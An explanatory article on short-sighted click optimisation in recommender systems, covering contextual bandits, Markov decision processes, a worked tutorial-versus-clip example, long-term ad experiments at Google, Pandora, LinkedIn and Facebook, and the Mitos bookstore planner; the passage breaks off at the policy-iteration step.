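# Short-term clicks and long-term user value in recommender systems

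## How a recommender chooses, and what makes it short-sighted

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, such as videos, books, news stories, bank offers or practice exercises. Websites began using recommenders in the 1990s, when their catalogues had grown too large for visitors to search comfortably. Most recommenders score each candidate item by how likely the person is to respond to it right now, usually with a click, and show the items with the highest scores. But people return to the same service for months or years, and what they see today can change what they want, know or tolerate later. Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied when choosing the item most likely to be clicked leaves the person or the platform worse off later, and they have built recommenders that treat successive recommendations as connected decisions. Discussions of this work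 often conflate whether the system accounts for effects far enough in the future with whether its measure of success is good for the user.

### Predicting the next choice

The classic method is collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will choose from the choices of people with similar histories. Shani, Heckerman and Brafman (2005), in *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, trace it to the habit of asking friends which film to rent. Instead of a few friends who know your taste, an online system has a huge number of strangers to draw on, so it has to find the ones whose past choices predict yours. If a reader has bought novels A and B, and most customers who bought both went on to buy C, the system puts C at the top of her list. Early systems asked users for star ratings. Later ones mostly recorded a 1 for every item bought and a 0 for everything else, on the assumption that people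 like what they buy.

The method needs a history to work from. A news story that is an hour old has none, and neither does a first-time visitor, a difficulty that goes by the name of cold start. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, met it on the front page of Yahoo, where editors kept adding and removing articles, and answered it with a contextual bandit. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine: a gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and has to find the good ones while playing. In the news version each article is a machine, and every visit runs through the same steps:

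1. The algorithm observes the visitor and the available articles, both described by lists of features. This description is the context.
2. It picks one article to show.
3. It receives a payoff of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. It learns nothing about the articles it did not show.
4. It updates its estimates and waits for the next visit.

With these payoffs, an article's expected payoff is its click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the system showed it. Maximising payoff therefore means maximising clicks.

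The third step creates a problem. An algorithm that always shows the article with the best record so far may never find out that a newer one is better. It has to explore, which means showing some items partly in order to learn about them. The crude way, called ε-greedy, is to show a random article on a small fraction ε of visits. A cleverer way is to add a bonus for uncertainty. The algorithm that Li and colleagues proposed, LinUCB, gives article $a$ the score

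$$x^\top\hat\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}$$

and shows the article with the highest score. Here $x$ is the context and $\hat\theta_a$ holds the weights the algorithm has learned for that article, so the first term is the predicted chance of a click. The matrix $A_a$ sums up the contexts in which the system has already shown the article. The square root is large where experience is thin and shrinks as it accumulates, and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts. On a record of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, the method won 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context.

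Plenty of current systems do not even explore. According to *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026), the prevalent recommenders of recent years are neural networks that learn from historical data alone, and they can get stuck on a poor policy as a result. (A policy is a rule for which recommendation to make in which situation.)

### Why clicks

Clicks became the usual measure of success because they arrive within moments, are plentiful, and each belong to a particular list of recommendations. By contrast, a subscription renewal, the example used by Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, comes once a month, after the subscriber has seen many rankings, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit among them. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*,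 liken the task to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health. They also point to how large companies are organised, with separate teams running the home page, the search results and the playlists, and each team tuning its own part for immediate outcomes.

The industry knows this is a compromise. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe objectives shifting in the past few years from short-term signals towards retention, meaning whether and how soon people come back. Using data from Pinterest, the image-sharing service, they studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour that preceded a rise to three or more active days in each of the next two weeks. Only about 4% made that change. Clicks on images seemed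 to predict it, but the association turned negative when the researchers compared each person's clicks per image seen with that person's own recent norm. The association for saving images stayed positive. These correlations don't show that clicking drives people away, but they do suggest that a high click count partly reflects how many images a person scrolled past.

Clicks are still useful, because most of what a recommender has to learn (who likes what) is the same whichever goal it serves. Rastogi and colleagues constructed a numerical example with 50 parameters in which click data determined 49 and only one needed long-term feedback. This reduced the long-term data needed by about 98%. The example was designed as a best case, but it helps explain why even researchers who want long-term outcomes start with click models.

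### What exactly is short-sighted

The literature calls a policy "myopic", or short-sighted, if it maximises the reward of the present recommendation and ignores the effect on later ones. A contextual bandit is short-sighted because it assumes that the item it shows now has no influence on the situation it will face next. TensorFlow's *Tutorial on Multi Armed Bandits in TF-Agents* explains that bandit algorithms therefore do not model how one state leads to another, credit a reward to earlier actions, or "plan ahead".

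*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes the same assumption in terms of people. Bandits and ordinary prediction models treat each visit as a new person drawn at random from the population of users. If Maria visits on Monday and again on Thursday, the algorithm treats her as two different people. This is harmless for a site that most people visit only once, but it does more harm as returning visitors make up more of the traffic.

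Designers can still include Maria's past clicks in the context a bandit uses, so that it chooses differently on Thursday than it did on Monday. But when the algorithm chooses on Monday, it gives no weight to how that choice will change Maria by Thursday.

Exploration and planning are easy to confuse because both give up something now for something later, but a system can do either without the other. A bandit algorithm explores by using some visits to learn which articles people click, then applies what it has learned to later visits by any user. Li and colleagues describe their aim as maximising clicks in the long run, which here means over many visits by any users. Planning means choosing an item for its effect on what the same person does afterwards.

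A bandit assumes that its actions don't affect what comes next, and sometimes this is close enough to true. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, measure how far the assumption fails with a number called action variation. It is the sum of the absolute differences between two actions' probabilities of reaching each next state, for the two actions that differ most in where they lead from the same state. It ranges from 0 to 2, and at 0 the assumption holds exactly, so treating the problem as a bandit loses nothing.

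### From predicting sequences to planning them

An n-gram model predicts the next event from the previous n−1 events. It does no planning, but it is the easiest starting point for understanding the standard planning tool. It was first used to guess the next word of a sentence, but the events can also be purchases or page views. The simplest estimate comes from counting. If customers bought book A 200 times and bought book B next 30 of those times, the estimated chance of B after A is 0.15.

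A model that predicts the next event from only the last one is a Markov chain, which is a set of states with probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the current state. A model that uses more history is also a Markov chain if each state includes that history. For example, if the state is the last three items bought, ⟨x₁, x₂, x₃⟩, then buying x₄ moves the customer to ⟨x₂, x₃, x₄⟩. This requires many states, since a catalogue of only 100 items yields a million three-item states.

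Wang and colleagues built a modern chain of this kind for Pinterest. Each state combines a part of the app with the user's last action there, and the chain stops when the session ends. The expected number of further feed views was 4.45 from the home feed alone and 7.80 after a user had opened an image there and saved it. So people who save images go on for longer. But the chain cannot show whether Pinterest could lengthen a session by showing different images, because it does not include Pinterest's choice of what to show.

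A Markov decision process (MDP) adds that choice to a Markov chain. Each recommendation is an action, and the probability of the next state depends on the present state and the recommended item. The customer may take that item, take something else or take nothing, and each response has its own probability and its own next state. Shani and colleagues turned an n-gram model of purchases at an online bookstore into an MDP along these lines. An MDP has four parts: the states, the actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$.

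A policy assigns an action to each state. To compare policies we need the total reward each one collects over time, and the usual practice is to shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: a reward one step away counts γ times its face value, two steps away γ², and so on. The expected discounted total from state $s$ onward is the value of that state. Under the best possible policy the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

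$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the user's next state, for the action that makes this sum largest. The quantity in the square brackets is the Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions from then on. If γ is 0, the second term disappears and the rule becomes that of a contextual bandit, which takes the action with the largest immediate reward.

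Shani and colleagues give the example of a shopping site whose customer would accept a video recorder with probability 0.6 and a camera with probability 0.5. The site may still do better to suggest the camera, because camera owners come back for accessories.

The rough planning horizon for a given γ is 1/(1−γ), which is the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step (1 + γ + γ² + …). Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, note that some planning algorithms search exactly that many steps ahead. With γ = 0.9 the horizon is 10 steps, but the weight of rewards declines gradually, and a reward ten steps away still carries about 35% of the weight of an immediate one. Maystre and colleagues interpret γ as the chance that a user stays with the service from one period to the next, which makes 1/(1−γ) the number of periods the service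 can expect to have that user.

The designer decides what counts as a step, so ten steps may be ten days or ten videos in a row. Maystre and colleagues point to two earlier systems that made one recommendation per step, one for news with γ = 0.4 and one for products with γ = 0.9. These values give horizons of about 1.7 and 10 recommendations, so a system described as sequential can still look less than two items ahead.

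### A worked example

Take a video service with a user who is a novice at some skill, say photo editing. On each visit the service can show one of two things. A flashy clip gets a click with probability 0.30, and the user remains a novice. A tutorial on the basics gets accepted with probability only 0.20, but a novice who accepts it becomes skilled, and a skilled user accepts whatever the service shows later with probability 0.50. Every click or acceptance earns a reward of 1. (The numbers are invented.)

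Let γ be 0.9. Always showing the clip earns 0.30 per visit, so its value is 0.30/(1−0.9) = 3.0. A skilled user is worth 0.50/(1−0.9) = 5.0. The service that shows the tutorial until the novice accepts it has a value V that satisfies

$$V=0.20\,(1+0.9\times5.0)+0.80\times0.9\,V$$

The first term covers acceptance, which brings a reward of 1 and makes the user skilled from the next visit on. The second covers refusal, which leaves the user a novice at the next visit. Solving gives V = 1.1/0.28, or about 3.93. The tutorial therefore has a much higher long-term value, although its expected immediate reward is lower on each visit by a novice.

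The result depends on γ:

| γ | Rough horizon (visits) | Always the clip | Tutorial until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 3.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.00 | 3.93 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 30.0 | 48.6 |

The two policies break even at γ = 5/7. Below that, showing the clip is the right answer to the problem as posed.

With unlimited exploration, a contextual bandit would correctly learn that novices click the clip 30% of the time and accept the tutorial 20% of the time. It would then show novices the clip, except when exploring. More data would not help, and neither would a context that records who is skilled, because the bandit does not model a novice becoming a skilled user. The action variation in this example is 0.4, well above the 0 at which the bandit's assumption holds.

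A short trial would support the bandit's choice of the clip. Over the first five visits, the clip gets 1.50 clicks on average and the tutorial policy gets 1.49. The tutorial policy is ahead only from the sixth visit on.

Policy iteration, a standard way of solving an MDP, shows how planning moves away from a short-sighted choice. The version that Shani and colleagues use starts from the short-sighted policy, which here is to show the clip and has a value of 3.0. It then calculates the value of deviating once, by showing the tutorial on this visit and going back to clips if the novice refuses. That is worth 0.20 × 5.5 + 0.80 × 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.26, which is more than 3.0, so the policy switches to the tutorial. Ronald Howard published the method in 1960. Maystre and colleagues recount that he later said the idea came from a problem at the retailer Sears, which had to decide which customers should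 get a catalogue.

Planning is harder in practice than in the example, because a real service has to estimate the probabilities, and a long horizon compounds the errors. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated MDPs with ten states and two actions each. They scored every policy with γ = 0.99 but let the planner, which saw only a small sample of data, use a lower value. With little data, the lower value could give the better policy, and the best γ tended to rise as the data grew. They attribute this to overfitting. At γ = 0 the same policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are (ties aside), while near 1 almost any policy can be optimal depending on those probabilities, so noise can lead the planner to many more wrong policies. Lefebvre and Durand argue that short horizons may have a further advantage when the system cannot observe the user's true state. This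 is normal for recommenders, which cannot directly observe whether a user is "skilled". A short horizon can therefore be a sensible choice, and a planner that loses to a bandit in an experiment may have had too little data.

### Three possible faults

The novice never gets the tutorial because the system's horizon is too short. It counts the right events but stops counting too soon. In principle, a larger γ and a model of how users change would fix this. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) still separates contextual bandits from reinforcement learning on this basis. Contextual bandits make one-step decisions, and reinforcement learning, the family of methods that learn policies for MDPs from experience, extends these to sequences.

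The reward may also be wrong. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. In their model the platform aims only at the user's welfare, but it can still go wrong because it infers what people want from what they do. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a related result by Anwar and Hardt that a recommender can exploit the gap between what tempts users and what serves them, by steering them towards options with high engagement and low satisfaction. Planning further ahead does not fix this if the recommender still measures success by engagement.

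A recommender may also gain by changing the user. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content matches them. A system that maximises engagement over a long horizon therefore has an incentive to move people towards those tastes. In their simulation, reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single spot. A short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, though less far, so keeping the horizon short reduces the problem without removing it. Correcting short-sightedness requires a system that takes account of how its choices change people, which also creates the incentive to change them. When the paper was written, nobody had measured how much of this happens on real platforms.

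Raising γ from 0 to 0.9 in the novice example lengthens the recommender's horizon but doesn't change the reward, which is still a click. The calculation uses only one fact about skilled users, that they click half the time. The tutorial seems like a good outcome because we think of being skilled as good. If the state were called "hooked" and the tutorial were replaced with a video that gets people hooked, every number in the table would stay the same.

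## Google search ads: short experiments and long-run losses

In the photo-editing example, a trial of five visits would have favoured the flashy clip, because the tutorial only pulled ahead later. Google found a real case of this in the ads on its search pages. Companies usually decide whether to adopt a change by running an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version, B, while a comparison group keeps the old version, A. These tests typically last three days to three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A test of that length is long enough to see revenue go up when B shows more ads, but people may take longer to change how they respond to them.

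In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe a method developed at Google for measuring how seeing ads changes people's inclination to click on later ones. They call a decrease ads blindness and an increase ads sightedness.

### Measuring what users have learned

The obvious experiment is to show one group more ads for several months and watch its click rate. But that group differs from the comparison group in two ways at once: it has a more crowded page in front of it today, and it has months of crowded pages behind it. The effect of today's page is often much the larger of the two, and it shifts with the season and with every update to the ad system. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, an article about the same work, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe it as practically impossible to correct for those shifts with statistics. They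 changed the experiment instead:

1. Both groups get the same page for a while, to check that they behave alike.
2. One group gets version B and the other gets version A, usually for about three months.
3. Both groups get the same page again. Since the pages are now identical, any difference in clicking must come from what users learned in step 2.

That experiment gives no results for months, so they ran a second one alongside it. Each day the team picked a new random set of users who almost always saw version A, showed them B for that day, and compared them with the people who had been seeing B all along. Both groups saw the same page that day and differed only in what they had seen before, so the researchers could follow users' learning as it happened.

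They did this for ten changes to the ranking of ads and to the ad load, meaning the number of ads shown. In each case the users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly along the curve

$$L(t)=L_\infty\,(1-e^{-t/\tau})$$

where $L(t)$ is the learned change after $t$ days, $L_\infty$ is the level at which it settles, and $\tau$ sets the speed. One value of $\tau$ fitted all ten changes reasonably well.

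Whether people became blinder to ads or more sighted depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked, measured by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to. This let the team build a model that predicts the long-run change from quality measures available in a short test. Each data point required a study of about three months, so the researchers had very few and kept the model simple to avoid fitting noise. The model worked for a fairly large class of changes to the ad system, but they found the effects of changes to the look of the search results page much harder to predict.

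Google tracked people by cookies, the small files that a browser stores. Many people delete theirs, so one objection is that anyone Google could follow for three months was perhaps unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality reliably predicted their results, and there is no reason for it to predict a bias of that sort. This is a good argument that the learning is real, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is among people who clear their cookies.

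### How revenue can rise and then fall

Revenue from ads is a product of several factors, and they don't all move at the same speed. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, wrote out a version modelled on Google's:

$$\text{revenue}=\text{sessions}\times\frac{\text{ads}}{\text{session}}\times\frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{ad}}\times\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{click}}$$

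Showing more ads raises the number of ads per session immediately. Blindness then lowers clicks per ad, and annoyance lowers the number of sessions.

Suppose a service shows 20% more ads. The extra ones sit in worse positions, so clicks per ad drop by 10% on the first day. Over the following months users learn to click 10% less again and to visit 3% less often, with $\tau$ at 60 days. (These numbers are invented.) Relative to a comparison group at 1.00, the factors develop like this:

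| | Sessions | Ads per session | Clicks per ad | Cost per click | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Day 14 | 0.99 | 1.20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Eventually | 0.97 | 1.20 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

A two-week test would end with revenue 5% ahead of the comparison group's. Daily revenue would drop below the comparison group's after about 52 days and settle 6% behind. Running the two-week test on more users would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not show the later loss.

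I held the cost per click constant, but it could fall too if advertisers found their ads less effective and left. Even a long test of this kind would miss that drop, because both groups of users see ads from the same advertisers.

In response to its findings, Google changed the auction that selects and orders ads in 2011 to account for the long-run effect of showing an ad and to give more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the ad load on mobile search by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for users and the business, and they conclude that "more ads equals more money" might hold in short tests but is misguided in the long run. The experiments are better evidence for this conclusion than the business result, since much else about mobile search changed during those two years.

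### Other services, other results

Pandora, an internet radio service, ran a longer experiment on audio ads, described in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024). From June 2014 to April 2016, it gave nine groups of listeners different ad loads. Including the comparison group, almost 35 million people took part. The nine groups had three, four or six breaks an hour, with one ad per break, two ads per break, or breaks that alternated between one and two. Pandora could not always find an advertiser, so the loads people actually heard ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour.

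By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1%. The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months, and an experiment of about a month would have underestimated it by a factor of three. Shorter listening on active days accounted for about 18% of the decline. The rest came from people listening on fewer days or not at all.

So a short test at Pandora would have been badly wrong about the size of the loss, but right about its direction. It's also not clear that the extra ads lost money. One more ad an hour was a 28% increase over the normal load, and if listening fell by 2%, people still heard about a quarter more ads in total. More of them also took out ad-free subscriptions, at $4.99 a month. (The paper does not discuss what Pandora should have done, under an agreement with its management.)

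LinkedIn's result was even milder. Yan and colleagues used Google's method of daily comparison on LinkedIn's feed, varying the minimum gap between ads while keeping ad quality constant. They tested each setting on about a million members for roughly three months. Members who saw more ads learned to click on them less, but this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate effect, and more ads generally still meant more revenue. However, most of the learned effects were still growing when the data ended, and they were largest among the least active members, who account for a small share of total clicks.

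A search experiment by Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang seems to directly contradict Google's. According to Kinni (2024), in *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*, an American search engine moved 17% of its most prominent ads to the side of the page for half of nearly 3 million users for two months in 2017. The users with fewer prominent ads gradually used the search engine less, and the drop persisted. Sahni and Zhang infer that people liked the page better with the ads, some of which led to new websites that the ordinary results missed.

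The experimenters did not ask users whether they were satisfied, and the number of searches is a tricky measure of satisfaction. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* points out that worse results can temporarily make people search more, because they have to try again. Here, searches declined slowly, and most among people who also used other search engines, which looks more like people gradually leaving than a response to a better page. A better page might also reduce searches, but that drop should have appeared at once.

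Facebook has the longest experiment. Since 2013 it has shown almost no ads to a random group of users, who made up 0.5% of the total in 2022. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, drawn from this group and from ordinary users. Each person was offered a sum of money to give up Facebook for a month, with a small chance that the offer would be carried out. The median price was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference well within the margin of error. But the people with ads spent 9.4% less time on the site. Time spent would therefore have suggested to the company that ads made Facebook noticeably worse for users, which the users' own valuations don't show.

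There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. Five of the seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the research. The survey also covered only people who had been active in the past month, so it missed anyone the ads had already driven away, and at Pandora such people accounted for about 40% of the loss. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of averages over active users. And comparing normal ads with almost none doesn't show what happens when a platform exceeds the normal load.

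### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The Google study measured users' willingness to click on ads, the Pandora study measured hours of listening, and the Facebook study measured how much people would have to be paid to give up the service. People can learn to ignore ads and still visit as often, and they can visit a little less without valuing the service any less.

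The quality of the ads probably explains most of what remains. Sahni and Zhang's experiment moved only ads that had scored well enough to earn a prominent position. If good ads make people more likely to look at ads, as Google found, demoting them could well do harm.

*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) tested the quality of ads separately from their quantity. For the experiment, 1,810 American Facebook users installed a browser extension. For some, the extension hid enough ads to cut the ad load by 82%, which raised active time by only 6%. For others, it kept the number of ads the same but swapped in ads that Facebook had chosen for other people. This reduced active time by 13% in the long run, a larger effect than hiding most ads had.

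How much an ad intrudes must matter as well. A searcher can skip an ad, but a Pandora listener has to wait for it to finish. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from comparing services that differ in many other ways.

### From ads to recommendations

People put up with ads to get something else, but recommended videos are often what they came for. An extra ad also brings in money directly, because advertisers pay for each click. Google's 50% cut therefore does not mean that a video site should show half as many recommendations.

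The way people learn from bad clicks should carry over. Someone who has followed a few misleading headlines will be slower to follow the next one, whoever paid for it. Sigerson and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off several parts of its ranking formula that favoured quality, with the clickbait penalty among the most important. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

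Such reversals seem to be rare. Most workshop participants did not consider them a common problem, and thought the published literature exaggerates them because they make interesting papers. At Netflix, a review of 200 tests found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. I would be cautious about that figure, because the reversals at Facebook and YouTube may each have taken more than two months to show. Companies also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run for long are not a representative sample.

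An ordinary A/B test usually gets the direction of a long-term effect right but can be far off on its size. It is least reliable for changes that sacrifice quality for immediate clicks or revenue. A recommender that maximises clicks can make that sacrifice every time it picks an item, so reversals may be more common for such recommenders than the low rate among product changes in general suggests.

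Google dealt with the problem by measuring better. It did not build a Markov decision process, with states for each user and a plan over future searches. In the terms of the Bellman equation, it estimated the later consequences of showing an ad and added them as a correction to the immediate reward, and the auction went on choosing ads for one page at a time. Its learning measurements were averages over whole groups of users. This works well when a bad ad is bad for nearly everybody. It would work less well for the photo-editing tutorial, which has a delayed benefit only for novices. (Later methods combine several early signals to predict a late outcome, as Spotify did for podcasts.)

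The correction made the system account for longer-term effects without changing how it measured success. It gave ad quality more weight because ad quality predicted what users would click on later.

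## An online bookstore: planning from purchase sequences

In August 2002, the Israeli online bookstore Mitos began using a model that planned ahead for individual customers. Shani and colleagues had built the model, a Markov decision process, from the shop's own records. Whenever customers put something in their cart, the shopping-cart page showed them three books the model recommended. On a typical day, 5,000 to 6,000 people visited the site and around 900 of them put at least one item in a cart. The catalogue held more than 15,000 items.

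*Reinforcement learning based recommender systems* (2021), a survey of the field, traces the idea back to WebWatcher, a 1997 system for recommending web pages. Shani and colleagues cite a 2001 project that used an MDP to suggest routes and shops to people in an airport, though its designers set the probabilities by hand and tested it on students. Mitos was one of the first places where such a system served paying customers, and the system's designers published a live comparison with a system that only predicts.

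A planner that learns from scratch through standard reinforcement learning begins with more or less random choices and takes a long time to improve, which no shop owner would accept. So the designers worked in two stages. They first used past sales to predict what people buy without recommendations, and then turned those predictions into a model of what people do when they see recommendations.

### Predicting the next book

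A customer's state at Mitos is the ordered list of the last k items she chose. The deployed system uses k = 3 and fills the list with blanks if she has chosen fewer. The state leaves out her age, her gender and everything she did earlier. The order of her choices matters. For example, Shani and colleagues noticed that people who bought the science fiction of Roger Zelazny, whose novels draw on mythology, often went on to buy books about Greek or Hindu myths, but people who started with the mythology books did not seem to move on to Zelazny. Zimdars, Chickering and Meek (2001), in *Using Temporal Data for Making Recommendations*, had already rearranged customer histories so that ordinary collaborative filtering could use this kind of order.

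Applied to the last three items, the counting estimate from n-gram models is:

$$P(x_4\mid x_1,x_2,x_3)=\frac{\text{count}(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)}{\text{count}(x_1,x_2,x_3)}$$

Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood estimate, because it makes the recorded purchases as probable as possible. It works well when the counts are large. But 15,000 items can form more than 3 trillion sequences of three, and the system had data on only about 89,000 of them, with an average of four different items following each. Suppose only one customer has bought books A, B and C in that order, and that customer then bought D. The formula gives D a probability of 1 after that sequence and every other book a probability of 0.

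Shani and colleagues stretched their data in three ways. One, which they borrowed from language modelling, is called skipping. If a customer bought A, B, C, D, E and F, then D is the best evidence of what people buy after A, B and C, but E and F are some evidence too, since another customer might go straight from C to E. So when $x_j$ turns up later in a sequence than the item right after $x_i,x_{i+1},x_{i+2}$, the model adds a fraction to its count:

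$$\frac{1}{2^{\,j-(i+3)}}$$

In this example, D gets a count of 1, E gets 1/2 and F gets 1/4. Dividing by the total of 1.75 turns these into probabilities of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

Their second improvement, which they had not found in earlier work, lets similar sequences share data. They score the similarity of two states $s$ and $t$ by

$$\text{sim}(s,t)=\sum_{m=1}^{k}\delta(s^m,t^m)\,(m+1)$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if both states have the same item in position $m$ and 0 if they don't. Position 1 is the oldest purchase. With k = 3, a match there adds 2 to the score, a match in the middle adds 3, and a match on the latest purchase adds 4. The new estimate is half the old one and half a weighted average over similar states:

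$$P_{\text{new}}(s'\mid s)=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s)+\tfrac12\,\frac{\sum_t \text{sim}(s,t)\,P_{\text{old}}(s'\mid t)}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number that makes the second part add up to 1 over all next states. In the earlier example, the only customer who had bought ⟨A, B, C⟩ bought D next, so the old estimates, ignoring skipping, are 1 for D and 0 for E. Suppose that customers who had bought ⟨Z, B, C⟩ bought D next 40% of the time and E 60% of the time. That state has a similarity of 7 to ⟨A, B, C⟩, which has a similarity of 9 to itself. If no other state is similar, the weighted sums are 9 × 1 + 7 × 0.4 = 11.8 for D and 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 for E, or 0.74 and 0.26 after division by 16. Averaging these with the old estimates gives D a probability of 0.87 and E a probability of 0.13.

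The last improvement is a mixture of models. A long history tells you more about a customer, but a short one has more data behind it. The system therefore averages three predictions, one from the last purchase, one from the last two and one from the last three:

$$P(x)=\tfrac13\big[P_1(x\mid x_3)+P_2(x\mid x_2,x_3)+P_3(x\mid x_1,x_2,x_3)\big]$$

If D follows C 6% of the time and follows B and C 12% of the time, the mixture lowers the estimate from 0.87 to (0.06 + 0.12 + 0.87)/3 = 0.35. Shani and colleagues say that weights learned from data would probably give better predictions than equal weights.

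The designers tested the predictive model on the purchases of 10,820 Mitos customers. They fitted it to 90% of the customers and checked how highly it ranked the items that the other 10% bought next. With all three improvements, the model beat a commercial tool from Microsoft, even when that tool also used the order of purchases. It also beat a version of itself that ignored the order, even though ignoring the order leaves more data for each state. But the designers had left out every item with fewer than 100 purchases, which reduced the catalogue to 116 items. The test therefore covers only the most popular books, for which sparse data is least of a problem.

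### From predictions to recommendations

A predictive model could recommend the book a customer is most likely to buy next, but this gains the shop nothing if she would have bought it anyway. A test on old records cannot detect this, because it scores a model on how well it predicts purchases people made without its recommendations. In the 2002 version of their paper, Shani and colleagues call such tests useless for judging the MDP, which they expected to do worse on them than the predictive model.

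In the MDP, the reward is the shop's net profit on the item the customer buys, whether or not the system recommended it. If she buys nothing, her state stays the same.

The shop had no recommendations before the system arrived, so it had no record of how customers responded to them. The designers assumed that recommending a book $r$ multiplies the chance of buying it by some α greater than 1, and that recommending something else multiplies it by some β less than 1:

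$$P(r\mid s,\ r\text{ recommended})=\alpha\,P(r\mid s)$$

$$P(r\mid s,\ \text{another book recommended})=\beta\,P(r\mid s)$$

A single α for all books causes trouble. If α is 2, a book with a 60% chance of being the next purchase ends up with a chance of 120%. The deployed system used a separate value for each book:

$$\alpha_r=\frac{0.001+P(r)}{P(r)}$$

where $P(r)$ is how often customers in general buy the book. Multiplying this out shows what it does:

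$$\alpha_r\,P(r\mid s)=P(r\mid s)+0.001\times\frac{P(r\mid s)}{P(r)}$$

The ratio at the end is called lift, and it measures how much more likely this customer is to buy the book than customers in general. Take a bestseller that makes up 5% of all purchases and has a 10% chance of being this customer's next one. Its lift is 2, and recommending it raises the chance to only 10.2%. A guide to Norse myths that makes up 0.05% of purchases but has a 2% chance with this customer has a lift of 40, and recommending it raises the chance to 6%. The designers used lift because an earlier study of cross-selling had found that recommendations with high lift raise purchases the most. The formula sets β so that the probabilities add up to 1. It doesn't account for some customers following recommendations more readily than others, a difference that later systems learned to estimate.

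Later evidence from Amazon supports the basic assumption and also shows why β is needed. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) concludes that recommendations caused only about a quarter of the traffic that came through them. The rest came from convenience clicks by people who would have reached the product another way. So recommending a product brings it extra visitors, but counting every click on a recommendation would overstate the effect about fourfold.

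The system needed the values of α and β only to get started. Every two or three weeks, the site's administrator updated the model with records of what customers had seen and bought. To estimate how likely people are to buy a book when the system recommends it, the published update formula divides the number of purchases that followed a recommendation by the number of all purchases of that book from the same state. This is puzzling, because the natural divisor would be the number of times the system recommended the book. If the system showed a book 1,000 times and ten people bought it, all after seeing the recommendation, the right estimate is 1%, but the published formula moves the estimate towards 100%. This may be a slip in the article and not in the software. The formula matters for the simulation described below, which took its probabilities from the updated model.

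### Policy iteration

With states, actions, rewards and probabilities in place, the remaining task is to find the policy with the highest long-run profit. Policy iteration starts from the short-sighted policy $\pi_0$ and alternates between two steps. The evaluation step calculates what every state is worth under the current policy:

$$V_i(s)=R(s,\pi_i(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi_i(s))\,V_i(s')$$

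The improvement step then picks the best action in each state, taking those values as given:

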